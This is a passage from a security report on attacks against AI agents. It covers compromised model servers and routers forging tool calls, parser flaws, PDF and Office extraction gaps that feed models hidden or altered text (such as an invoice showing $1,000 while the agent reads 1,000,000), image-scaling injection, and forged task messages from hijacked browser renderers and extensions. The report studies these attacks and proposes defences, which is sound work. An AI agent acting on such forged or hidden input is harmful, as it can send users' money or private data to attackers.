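Each request to the model includes the results of earlier tool calls, so the server receives every email and file the agent has read during the task, often for many users at once.

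A flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, shows the kind of data an attacker could steal from a model server. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes how an attacker could upload a model file that declared more data than it contained. Versions before 0.17.1 read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory and copied what they found into a new model, which the attacker could then have the server send to him. He couldn't run code, but he could collect API keys, developers' instructions and other users' conversations. Attias, who also worked on this flaw, pointed out that engineers often connect Ollama to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that all the agent's tool results then pass through the server's memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* estimated that about 300,000 Ollama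 servers were reachable from the internet. An attacker running code inside vLLM should be able to read at least as much data as the Ollama flaw exposed.

An attacker who can run commands on a vLLM server should also be able to forge the model's replies, and so choose the tool calls of every agent that uses the server. This is an inference, since the vLLM advisories only describe running commands on the server and none demonstrates a forged tool call.

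The closest evidence concerns API routers, services that pass requests between agents and model providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router handles every prompt, reply and tool result as readable text. If it changes a tool call, the agent executes the changed version and cannot tell it from the provider's real response. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in use that could alter tool calls or steal secrets. A hijacked model server is in almost the same position, one step further from the agent.

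For an attacker in this position, the probability that the model refuses an injection no longer matters. In the notation used earlier, I(server) contains the tool calls of every connected agent, and only the harness's own checks, such as asking the user before it sends mail, can still stop them. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing injection defences, which assume that the text they inspect came from the trained model. It proposes that providers sign their responses so that the harness can detect changes made in transit. Signing should work against a dishonest router, but it would do little against an attacker who controls the server before the response is signed, because the signature would then cover the attacker's text.

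### Apache Tika: a file that reads other files

Apache Tika extracts text from many file formats. Its flaw CVE-2025-66516 involves PDF forms written in XFA, an XML-based format. An XML document can define an abbreviation whose full text comes from somewhere else, such as a file on the computer. A parser that follows the definition fetches that text with its own permissions. Exploiting this is called XML external entity injection, or XXE.

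In *CVE-2025-66516*, Apache's 4 December advisory, Allison (2025) rates the Apache Tika flaw as critical and describes it as XML external entity (XXE) injection through a crafted XFA form, but does not claim that it runs code. The glossary on Tika's *Security* page describes XXE as an attack in which "a malicious client could access data on your system" and lists command execution separately. On Apache's account, then, the flaw lets a crafted file access data that the parser can read, but not run code.

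Allison's advisory corrected an earlier entry, CVE-2025-54988, which had named Tika's PDF module as the affected package because the hostile file enters there. The bug and its fix were in tika-core, so operators who updated the PDF module stayed vulnerable unless they also had tika-core 3.2.2 or later. The earlier entry had also left out the package that contained the PDF parser in Tika's 1.x releases. The affected versions of tika-core run from 1.13 to 3.2.1.

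CISA marked exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept) in MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* record. CISA uses this label for flaws that have a public demonstration or a well-known method of attack, but no evidence of use in real attacks.

The table shows what an attacker could gain from each flaw in an ordinary upload service, such as a website that converts or previews files, and what an agent adds to that. The last column is an inference from how agents and pipelines work.

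| Flaw | What the process typically holds | In an ordinary upload service | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Documents waiting for indexing; keys to the file stores it reads and the database it fills | Code on the server, other customers' uploads and stored keys | Passages planted in the index under a trusted document's name, which the agent reads in later conversations |
| vLLM | The model; every user's prompts and tool results; the server's own keys | Code on the server and other users' media | Private material from many agents' errands, and control over their tool calls |
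| Tika | The uploaded file, plus any file its account can read | Files from the server, if the attacker can get at the output | A way to get at the output, if the secret ends up in the extracted text and the agent repeats it in a summary |

The planted passage in the first row is a mixed chain, and upgrading the library doesn't remove the passage from the index. The Tika attack would work even if the model only summarised the document as intended, because the secret would be part of the text it received.

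### Flaws disclosed since August 2026

Researchers keep finding such bugs, many of them in software far below the application. The most far-reaching is probably CVE-2026-125396 in Ghostscript, which turns PDF and PostScript files into images. PostScript is a programming language as well as a page format, so Ghostscript runs each PostScript file as a program, in a sandbox meant to stop the program from accessing files or starting commands. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) reports that a crafted file could exploit a use-after-free bug in the font code to turn off the sandbox.

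An application can run Ghostscript without its developer knowing. Common image libraries such as ImageMagick and Pillow identify a file by its contents, not its name, so they pass PostScript to Ghostscript even if the file is labelled as a photograph. The security firm pwn.ai ran commands through about ten products this way. In Roundcube, a webmail program, the recipient only had to open the message for the commands to run. iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* adds that outsiders could reach Google's document pipeline until Google closed the path on 10 November. An agent harness that resizes an image before showing it to the model may well use the same libraries.

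Ghostscript's developer, Artifex, had fixed the flaw in version 10.08.0 on 8 September. SC Media's *Critical Ghostscript vulnerability allows remote code execution* reports that the same release fixed CVE-2026-39919, an overflow that a JPEG 2000 image inside a PDF could trigger. But updating a server's operating system doesn't update a copy of Ghostscript inside a container, where document-processing workers often run.

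In pwn.ai's tests, the commands ran as the low-privilege account that does the rendering. This limits the damage somewhat if a web service gives rendering its own account. The manager's laptop has less protection, because the harness and any image library it loads normally run under her account.

Pillow, the library whose error message leaked vLLM's memory address, had a large security release, version 13.0.0, on 16 October. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) describes one flaw, CVE-2026-112900, that resembles the one in Unstructured. Pillow passed the filename of an EPS image (a PostScript format) to Ghostscript without checking it, and a crafted name could make Ghostscript run a second file. Pillow's maintainers rate the flaw as moderate because the attacker has to control the filename, while its score in the CVE record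 is 9.2 out of 10. The higher rating may be more accurate for an agent whose harness saves email attachments under the names their senders gave them. The release also fixed a flaw that let a crafted FlashPix image run a command when opened, whatever its filename, if an optional package was installed.

A file doesn't have to reach an image or document parser to run code. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) describes a bug in the software that decompresses Brotli, a format common on the web. The bug affects several widely used programs, but researchers have demonstrated code execution only on one build of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser.

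AI is speeding up the search for these flaws. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found the Ghostscript flaw with AI's help, and Anthropic used Claude to find one of the Pillow bugs. In September, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Claude Opus 5 to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees and reach an internal code repository. Hacktron attributes the break-in to a memory overflow combined with a misconfigured sign-on system. Attackers can use the same models, which makes a delay like the 88 days at Unstructured more dangerous.

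The reports on the Ghostscript and Pillow flaws mention no real attacks, but attackers have exploited other document software. Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months* (2026) describes hostile PDFs, the earliest from November 2025, that used an unpatched flaw in Adobe's reader. Opening one ran a script that collected details of the victim's system and could fetch further exploits. The decoy text was in Russian and about gas supplies, which suggests the attackers chose their targets carefully.

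That campaign went unnoticed for months and was discovered because someone submitted a sample to a public analysis service. A company whose pipeline processes a hostile email automatically is less likely to submit a sample, because no person sees the file. The lack of reported attacks on these libraries is therefore weak evidence, at best, that they aren't being attacked.

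## Files that give the model a different text from the one people see

A parser can mislead an agent even if it has no exploitable bug. When an office manager opens a supplier's invoice, a PDF viewer or spreadsheet program draws the page for her. Her agent usually gets its copy from different software, which extracts the text and ignores much of how the page looks. An extraction divergence is a difference between the text this software passes to the model and what a person sees in the same file. An attacker who knows how both programs work can make a valid file that shows the manager one text and gives her agent another.

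### How a PDF becomes text

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. The commands that draw text contain character codes, and a font supplies a shape for each code. The codes don't have to follow any standard alphabet, so the same code can draw an R in one file and a comma in another.

An extractor turns the codes back into text using a table in the font that maps them to Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. If the table is missing, it tries to infer each character from the name the font gives its shape. If that fails too, it treats the code itself as a Unicode number. A viewer draws the shapes without using the table, so the page looks the same even if the table is wrong.

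Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, searched systematically for ways the drawn page and the extracted text can differ, and confirmed 25. In three of them, the file gives the extractor the wrong text for what the page shows. An attacker can change one entry in the font's table so that the code that draws an R is extracted as an A. PDF also lets an author attach replacement text to a passage, which is useful for screen readers, so a page can show "SAFE" while some extractors return "FRAUD".

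Eleven gaps let an attacker add text that people can't see. The attacker can make the text white on a white page, transparent or microscopic, place it beyond the edge of the page or under a picture, or use a drawing mode that leaves no mark. Many extractors still pick up this text because they read the drawing commands without working out how the page will look.

Three more gaps involve reading order. Suppose a page shows six entries in two columns, and a person reads across the rows as A B C D E F. If the file lists the left column first, an extractor that follows the file's order returns A C E B D F. On an invoice, this could pair an item with the wrong price. The last eight gaps use fonts with missing information. Viewers can still display these fonts, but extractors fill in the missing information in different ways, so an English word may come out with its letters rearranged or as Chinese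 characters.

The PDF standard allows many of these constructions, and some serve useful purposes such as accessibility, so vendors often have no bug to fix.

The trick is also older than language-model agents. Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *PDF Mirage*, made fonts whose displayed shapes didn't match the underlying characters, and used them to attack services that extract text from PDFs. In a reproduction of the system that the networking conference INFOCOM used to assign papers to reviewers, they could get a paper assigned to a chosen reviewer by swapping its key words for the reviewer's. They also replaced plagiarised text with gibberish that still displayed as the original, leaving just enough unaltered to get a believable similarity score from the plagiarism checker Turnitin. They got disguised papers indexed by Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo, but the attack failed on Google.

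### The software between the file and the model

Liu and Ming tried their 25 gaps on 16 programs and services that process PDFs. Every gap worked on at least one of them. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest gaps, with 9, and PDFium, Chrome's PDF engine, had the most, with 22.

They then tested seven commercial models in March 2026 through the vendors' official APIs. Each test file was a short document, such as a news story about a library reopening, whose extracted text contained a claim or an answer that the page didn't show. The researchers asked for a summary or one specific fact, ten times per file. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 of the 25 gaps, the most of any model, and Gemini 3 was exposed to 12, the fewest.

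A gap counted as exposed if it worked even once in ten attempts, but of the 169 combinations of gap, service and type of question that worked at least once, 161 worked at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs on the same documents with the gap removed, no model produced the attacker's version.

The extraction software seems to matter more than the model. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a lot in ability, but Liu and Ming found the same 15 exposed gaps in all three. GPT-5.4 had 21 through OpenAI and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Gemini's web chat had none on documents of up to 80 pages, probably because it read pictures of the pages. On a 120-page document it had 21, apparently because it had switched to extracted text without telling the user. An attacker could therefore get around the protection by adding filler pages.

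The same gaps can reveal which extractor an application uses. Liu and Ming built a four-page test file from which each of the 16 programs and services extracted different text. They offer it as a tool for auditors, but an attacker who can upload a file and see the application's answer could also use it to choose a gap that will work. The test would be less precise on a commercial product, because the product's own clean-up steps may change the text.

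These counts don't measure how much damage the gaps could do, because the tests hid only harmless claims and didn't check whether a model would obey instructions hidden the same way. The counts can also change whenever vendors update their extraction software. GPT-5.5, for example, had 18 exposed gaps, down from 21 in GPT-5.4, because three ways of hiding text no longer worked.

### Looking for hidden instructions

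Many attackers will want to use such gaps for ordinary prompt injection. A common defence is to run a classifier over the extracted text to look for instructions. But the extractor has already discarded a valuable clue, that the sentence was invisible to people viewing the page.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested how well detectors find instructions hidden in PDFs. The researchers generated 29,322 one-page PDFs from 4,983 base documents, hid instructions in 9,774 of them, and made harmless variants of the same documents for comparison. Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught about 25% of the hostile files in the test set. The researchers' own detector also used details of how the file drew the text, such as positions off the page and invisible drawing modes. It caught 971 of 973 hostile files and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946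 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.960 out of 1. Models that used only the drawing details scored 0.651 at best.

A false-alarm rate of 4% is still high for an office that receives few hostile files. If one file in 1,000 is hostile, the detector will flag about 40 harmless files for each real attack. The rate on real office files could be higher or lower, because nearly all the false alarms in the paper's totals came from the harmless variants rather than the untouched originals, and it isn't clear which of the two real files resemble more.

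The benchmark also shows how easily synthetic data can inflate a detector's score. A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted it because the model had learned to recognise markers left by their generator. In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of attack, their detector did badly on instructions hidden as acrostics, rating the hostile file as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, and they don't claim that it would work on arbitrary PDFs.

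### What extractors do with Office files

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of smaller XML files. The body of a report may be in one of them, its footers in another and its comments in a third. An extractor's output depends on which parts it reads, whether it applies the formatting that determines how a value appears, and how it arranges text laid out in two dimensions on the page.

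In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) examined which text ten widely used extractors return from documents. Li analysed the source code of several libraries to find where they could read text, then placed unique marker strings in test documents and checked which ones came out. In 31 places, or channels, at least one extractor's output differed from the normal on-screen view. In 19 of them, the extractor returned text a reader wouldn't see, such as hidden rows, speaker notes, shape names or image descriptions. In the other 12, it dropped text a reader would see, such as footers, footnotes and text boxes.

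Visible text can also change before it reaches the model. Excel stores a number separately from the rule for displaying it, and six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number without applying the rule. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned the four text boxes on a test slide in a different order from the one in which a person would read them. All six Word extractors joined adjacent fragments into one word. If an extractor also reads hidden text, an attacker can put a hidden "un" in front of a visible "authorized" so that the model reads "unauthorized".

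An operator can't simply block files with these features, because many real documents have them. Li checked 2,229 documents and found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and footers in 56% of Word files. In 7% of spreadsheets, a number format made the displayed value materially different from the stored one.

### False content without instructions

Li used these differences to build five attacks and tested them in October 2026 on four chat assistants (Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot) and four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and Claude Code). Li ran each attack ten times on each product, with an ordinary request such as "Summarize this file". An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. The last two columns below show each group's total for each attack, out of 40 trials.

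| Attack | What a person sees | What the model may receive | Chat assistants misled | Coding agents misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | A report that mentions no security certificate | The same report with a claim that the company holds one | 30 | 22 |
| Missing footer | A pump manual with a limit of 80 psi in the footer | The manual without the limit | 16 | 30 |
| Number format | A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 40 | 30 |
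| Changed order | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 35 | 5 |
| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 29 | 20 |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. Each system failed all ten trials of at least one attack, and Gemini failed every trial of all five attacks.

None of these files contains an instruction, so filters that look for instructions won't detect them, and training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help. The low injection rates that vendors report for their newest models don't apply here, because those tests measure whether a model disobeys its user. In Li's tests, the model does what the user asked but works from a false version of the file.

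A better model may not help either. In a separate experiment, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text from four of the attacks and asked a neutral question about each. All three models gave the attacker's answer in every trial, and the correct answer in every trial when they got the text of a clean document. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but those had been inflated by the same factor, so the sum matched.

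Li concludes that the attack's success depends on how the file reaches the model rather than on which model reads it. That is mostly right, but agents can choose how to read a file. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, and they were misled in less than a quarter of their trials. Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard text extraction and were misled in over 80%. Li saw the same contrast in Notion, a document application that lets users pick a model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered from the extracted text and failed all 50 trials, while Grok 4.6 also had a vision model look at the rendered document and failed none. A model that looks at the rendered page is safer, but it may not do so every time.

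The study used only a few documents per attack, and a language model graded the chat assistants' answers. More importantly, someone who has just read the file may notice that the answer is wrong. The danger is greater when one person inspects the file and another relies on the model's output, or when a company indexes a document and the agent draws on it months later.

### An invoice with two totals

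Suppose the supplier sends the office manager an invoice as a spreadsheet. The cell for the total stores 1,000,000, with a number format that divides the value by 1,000 for display. Accountants often use such formats to show figures in thousands. Excel shows $1,000, the amount she expected, so she tells her agent to pay the invoice.

The harness runs an extractor, which reads the stored value and returns 1,000,000 as the total due. The model then calls the payment tool with the supplier's account number and that amount. The harness can verify that the user asked for a payment, that she named this supplier and that the agent may use the tool, but it has no independent way to check the amount. A design that keeps untrusted text out of the agent's planning would probably also pay the wrong amount, since the plan (read the total and pay it) is correct.

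Li's tests support this chain up to the point where the agent reads the total. When asked for the amount due on such an invoice, three of the four coding agents gave the stored figure in at least nine trials out of ten. Nobody tested the payment step. A spending limit would probably stop a payment a thousand times too large, and so would a confirmation window that displays the amount, if the manager reads it.

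A smaller discrepancy would be harder to catch, and an attacker can produce one with a font. *Noroboto* (2026), an article by the legal software maker Tritium, describes a contract with an embedded font that displayed the governing law as "Maryland" when the stored text was "Delaware". Every platform Tritium tested reported Delaware from the Word version, and most did from the PDF. The same method could make an invoice display $4,800 while the agent reads $9,800. The higher amount might still be under the spending limit, and close enough to $4,800 that a busy manager would miss the difference.

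Changing a few words worked better than scrambling the whole text. The strongest models responded to gibberish by rendering the page and reading the image, but text that looked normal didn't prompt them to do this. Tritium doesn't say how many trials it ran, so its results are better evidence that the trick works than of how often it works.

### Rebuilding the human view

Li's proposed defence, Prism, replaces the extractor with software that works out what a person would see. The published specification for Office files determines most of what is displayed. Prism collects every piece of text in the file, removes what the normal view hides, applies the number formats and puts the pieces in order. In the invoice example, it would give the model a total of $1,000.

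This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, a popular extractor from Microsoft. But the specification doesn't cover every case. For example, people read the text boxes on a slide in an order that depends on where they appear on the screen. For such cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, has a vision model read both pictures, and reports an ambiguity if the two readings differ, which takes about 12 seconds. Nearly all presentations contain text boxes or drawings that may need this step, as do about 21% of Word files and 4% of spreadsheets.

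Prism stopped all five attacks and 28 more variants that Li made. When used only to compare an existing extractor's output with what a person sees, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, and in several of those the two really did differ. The method hasn't faced an attacker who designs files to evade it, and Li identifies some gaps. Its fast part doesn't yet cover slide content or the text in Excel charts, and it let through text half a point high. An embedded font like Tritium's would probably also get past it, because it reads the stored characters and doesn't check the shapes the font draws for them.

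Users may sometimes want the model to read the hidden text. Someone who asks for a summary of a presentation may want the speaker notes included, and an accountant may need the exact figure behind a rounded one. For these users, reporting how the two versions differ would be better than deleting the hidden text.

### Checking the text against the page

The most direct remedy is to render each page as an image and have the model read that, as Gemini's web chat appears to do with shorter documents. According to Li, this costs roughly a hundred times as much as text extraction, which may be why a vendor would switch methods for long files.

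Giving the model both a page's image and its extracted text does not reliably prevent these attacks. Claude receives both for each page of a PDF, according to Anthropic's documentation, yet 15 of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps worked on Claude through Anthropic's own interface. Unless something compares the two versions, the model may rely on the text.

Checking the fonts can reduce the computation this comparison needs. Markwood and colleagues proposed drawing each character a document uses from each of its fonts, then running optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, to see whether the shape matches the character code. They estimated that a paper would need 100 to 2,000 such checks, whereas OCR on the whole document would have to read 50,000 to 75,000 characters. Tritium built a similar check for the basic letters and digits. Font checks should catch a font that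 swaps letters, but they don't address hidden text, reading order or number formats.

Liu and Ming instead wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind their gaps without rendering the file. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds. Its rules recognised all 25 gaps, but they had written each rule for a gap they already knew. The scanner also flagged 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers for their fonts. They inspected 30 of these alarms and found that all were harmless and that ordinary typesetting software had caused most of them. They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer look, not to block files automatically.

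Images can also change before they reach the model, because many systems shrink large ones first. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) shows how an attacker can choose the pixels so that an instruction invisible at full size becomes readable in the smaller copy. The firm used this to extract a user's data through Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, and the attack also worked on several other products.

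The effect seems to depend heavily on how much the image shrinks. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 300 cases on four commercial models. With very aggressive shrinking, their attack succeeded 59% of the time on average. The rate was 18% at 128 by 128 pixels and under 6% at 336 by 336. In tests on web agents, only about 4% of attempts changed what the agent did. A harness could remove the discrepancy by showing the user the reduced image the model will receive.

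## Compromised browser processes and extensions that give the agent orders

An attacker who hides text in a file still needs the model to act on it. A web page can attack the browser as well as supply text. If a malicious page takes over the renderer process that displays it, the attacker's code can send messages to other parts of the browser. If one of those parts is the program that passes the user's requests to the model, the attacker can write a request in the user's place.

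Lee and colleagues tested this mixed chain on nine products and presented their results at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Two of the products, BrowserOS and Vibe, are open-source browsers with a built-in agent. The other seven are extensions that add an agent to Chrome. The researchers picked extensions from the first 40 results for "AI agent" in the Chrome Web Store in October 2025 and added some that were popular on GitHub.

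### One trusted process and many untrusted ones

The nine products have a similar structure. The user types a request into a task panel beside the web page. The panel sends it to a background script, which builds the query for the language model, sends it to the model's provider and carries out the actions in the reply. This script is the core of the harness. In the extensions and BrowserOS, it runs in a background process separate from the processes that display web pages.

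The agent also has to read pages and click on things in them, and pages run in renderer processes. An extension therefore inserts a small program, called a content script, into each page. The content script can read and change the page, and it exchanges messages with the background script through the privileged browser process.

A content script runs in the same renderer process as the page's own scripts. The JavaScript engine separates them by giving each its own variables and hiding the extension's messaging functions from the page, so an ordinary script on Trudy's page can't send the background script anything. But only the engine enforces this separation. If Trudy corrupts the renderer's memory and runs her own code there, she can directly use the lower-level messaging code beneath the hidden functions.

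Vibe instead gives the task panel its own renderer process and runs the agent in the browser process and a helper process. It still separates the processes that display untrusted web pages from those that communicate with the model.

### Forging the user's request

Suppose Trudy has broken into the supplier's site, and the office manager's agent opens a page there. Her exploit takes over the renderer, and her code then sends a message in the format the task panel uses for a new request. The browser process relays it to the background script, which gives the text to the model as if the manager had typed it. In Nanobrowser, one of the extensions, the message needs only a field that marks it as a new task and another that contains the task.

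Lee and colleagues trace the flaw to the developers, who assumed that new tasks would come only from the task panel and didn't check that they did. Content scripts are also allowed to send messages to the background script, so a message from a renderer isn't suspicious in itself.

Trudy doesn't need a sandbox escape for this, because even a confined renderer must be able to send messages for the browser to work. Her message is well formed and the privileged process handles it correctly, so she isn't exploiting a message-handling bug of the kind that Zheng and colleagues counted. The exploit gives her control of the renderer, and I(renderer), in the notation used earlier, already contains the actions she wants.

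A forged request also gives the attacker more influence over the model than text on a page does, because it appears to come from the user. Training a model to follow its user's instructions over a web page's doesn't help when the attacker appears to be the user. In exploratory tests, Lee and colleagues found that instructions hidden in a page always failed if the task took several actions, while forged requests got the agent to complete sequences of five or more. A model might still refuse a forged request that looks harmful, since it could refuse the same request from the real user. The paper reports no success rate for forged requests, so the 90% used in the earlier calculation is only an illustration.

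### Reading what the agent has stored

The second attack bypasses the model and targets data that agents keep between tasks, such as past conversations and the API key billed for model use. Many agents keep this data in the storage that Chrome provides for extensions. By default, an extension's content scripts can read its local storage.

After taking over the renderer, Trudy's code requests a stored item from the browser process, as the agent's content script might. The browser process checks whether that renderer contains the content script. It does, because the agent is visiting Trudy's page and put the script there, so the browser process returns the item.

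HARPA AI, another of the extensions, used safer storage that belongs to the extension's own origin, so content scripts can't open it. But content scripts could still get the stored items by requesting them through a message channel, and so could a compromised renderer.

Young Min Kim and Byoungyoung Lee had already shown in 2023 that a compromised renderer could forge a content script's messages to reach an extension's storage. Lee also co-wrote the 2026 paper, whose main contribution is the forged message from the task panel. An ordinary extension usually works on one site at a time, whereas the panel's messages can start almost any task on any site.

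### Eight of nine, and nine of nine

Forged requests worked on eight of the nine products tested, and theft from storage worked on all nine. These results are slightly narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract, which describes all the products as vulnerable to "these attacks".

| Product | What a forged request could make the agent do | What the attacker could read from storage |
|---|---|---|
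| BrowserOS (browser) | Read pages, open addresses, click, type, consult past chats | API key |
| Vibe (browser) | Read pages, consult past chats | API key |
| Nanobrowser | Read pages, open addresses, click, type, consult past chats | API key, past chats |
| Eko | Read pages, open addresses, click, type | API key, past chats |
| Magical | Read pages, open addresses | Name, email address |
| Bardeen | Read pages, open addresses | Name, email address |
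| HARPA AI | Read pages, consult past chats | API key, past chats |
| Sider | Read pages | API key, email address, past chats |
| WebPilot | Nothing | API key, past chats |

The first attack didn't affect WebPilot because it only reads and summarises certain pages. It can't control a website, so a forged request can't trigger anything dangerous. According to the paper's text, every product stores at least two sensitive items, but for BrowserOS and Vibe the results list only the API key.

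Sider accounts for 6 million of the roughly 7 million users across the six extensions with published counts. A forged request could make Sider read pages but not click or type. Of the three products that could do everything on a website, only Nanobrowser had a published count, about 50,000 users. If agents like Sider become able to act on websites without changing how they handle messages, many more people will be exposed to the more serious attack.

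### Two errands for the attacker

The researchers built two longer demonstrations. In the first, the victim used BrowserOS and was signed in to a test copy of HotCRP, a website where academics submit papers for review. The attacker's page took over the renderer and forged a request. The agent went to HotCRP, downloaded the victim's unpublished paper, summarised its abstract and then visited the attacker's site with the summary in the web address. The attacker could read the summary in the site's visit log.

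The second demonstration used Nanobrowser and Gmail, and combined both attacks. The exploit first read the victim's past chats from storage, which showed that the victim had been looking for job candidates. A forged request then made the agent use this information to write a recruitment email with a malicious link and send it from the victim's Gmail account to a person the attacker chose. Because the email came from the victim's real account and matched the victim's real search for candidates, the recipient had little reason to distrust it.

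Lee and colleagues credit Chrome's site isolation, introduced in 2018, with stopping 94 reported bugs of a kind that let one website's script into another site's pages. Site isolation didn't help in either demonstration, because the agent itself crossed between sites and had permission to do so.

The researchers ran these tests on an old browser version, Chromium 130. They installed the extensions on it and rebuilt the two agentic browsers on the same version, then exploited two flaws that were already public. One was a bypass of the V8 sandbox, an inner barrier meant to contain memory errors in Chrome's JavaScript engine. This barrier is separate from the sandbox around the whole renderer process. The attack did not require escaping that outer sandbox, but taking over the renderer still required two flaws.

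The results therefore show that the agents' designs were unsafe once an attacker had compromised a renderer, but not that anyone could have attacked an up-to-date copy of these products at the time. The researchers left out closed-source browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, because these are much harder to analyse. Any product that accepts a task without checking where it came from should have the same weakness, but the study didn't measure how many closed-source browsers have it.

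### How often renderer exploits become available

The risk from a compromised renderer depends on how easily an attacker can take one over. Lee and colleagues counted 295 Chrome flaws in the CVE catalogue from January 2023 to December 2025, with an average of about six memory-corruption flaws a month. On average, at least one flaw every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer.

That comes to about 18 flaws in three years, out of roughly 216 memory-corruption flaws. Most memory-corruption flaws therefore had no known way to run code, and writing a working exploit for one that does takes skill and time. But the catalogue leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept to themselves. Chromium's developers warn that determined attackers can compromise a renderer and that exploitable bugs will probably keep turning up.

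A new exploit for an up-to-date browser is valuable, and using it widely risks exposing it. Exploits for old flaws are much cheaper and work on any browser that hasn't been updated. Trail of Bits notes that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Chromium's source code is public, so an attacker can study a fix before these browsers receive it.

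As a rough estimate, suppose flaws that allow code execution in a renderer become public at random, once every two months on average. If a browser is t months behind Chromium, the chance that at least one such flaw is public but still unpatched in it is 1 − e^(−t/2), or about 39% at one month and 78% at three. Real disclosures may come in clusters, and a flaw in the newest Chromium may not affect an older build. Still, a browser that is always several months behind will be open to some public flaw most of the time.

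People who use an agent that runs as a Chrome extension get Chrome's patches whenever Chrome updates, but people who use an agentic browser have to wait for its maker to adopt Google's changes and ship a new version.

People now use AI models to look for browser flaws. Security Now!'s *You can't hide from LLMs* (2026) covers a March post by Anthropic about its partnership with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security. When a browser's maker finds more of its own bugs, attackers have fewer to discover, and users who update quickly are safer. Users of a browser that is slow to ship fixes may be worse off for a while, because attackers have more published fixes to study. The browser's maker could offset much of that risk by shipping fixes sooner, without changing its agent.

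### Checking who sent the message

Lee and colleagues propose a fairly simple fix for the forged request. The background script would accept a new task only if the message came from the extension's own origin and from the address of its task panel.

This works because a renderer can't set the identity attached to its own messages. The browser process keeps a table of which process belongs to which website and uses it to label every message it relays. If Trudy's code sends a forged task, the label shows her site's origin, and the background script rejects it. She would have to take over the browser process to change the label. A browser can therefore meet Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of a foolproof way to identify the source of a request when the request is a message between processes, although the requirement is hard to meet for an idea inside a model.

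The origin check removes most of what the attacker gained from the exploit, but it doesn't stop instructions hidden in the page's text. To counter those, the researchers tested a second model that checks the agent's actions against the user's request. This report covers that experiment later, with the defences.

For storage, they recommend removing content scripts' direct access, which developers can do with a Chrome setting that limits an extension's local storage to its trusted parts. A content script that needs a stored value would ask the background script, which would return only items on a list of harmless ones, such as the user's colour theme. Developers have to keep that list short to avoid reopening the gap that HARPA AI left. Sider let its content scripts read the API key to check whether the model was available, but its background script could have run that check.

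Vibe doesn't offer extensions' storage functions, so it can't use Chrome's setting, and its browser process would have to enforce the same rule itself. The researchers' sample code for each repair to the extensions is only a few dozen lines long.

The researchers reported the flaws to all nine vendors. When they wrote the paper, BrowserOS had fixed them and the others had not replied. BrowserOS later moved its user's requests to a local server, but an ordinary web page could send forged tasks to that server without any memory exploit.

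### Extensions inside the trusted page

The origin check works only if the trusted panel contains only the vendor's code, but a malicious extension may be able to put its own code there.

In September 2026, the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks that used an extension to hijack the AI assistants in five Chromium-based products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that in these products, the model runs on the vendor's servers, while a component in the browser can see the screen, open files or take actions. This component accepts commands only from a trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome.

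This is already a kind of origin check, and it should reject a message from a random website. But extensions exist partly to change web pages. The attacker's extension used two common permissions that ad blockers also use, one to alter pages and one, called declarativeNetRequest, to alter the browser's network traffic. With them, the extension inserted its own code into the vendor's trusted page. The browser accepted any order from that code because it came from the right origin.

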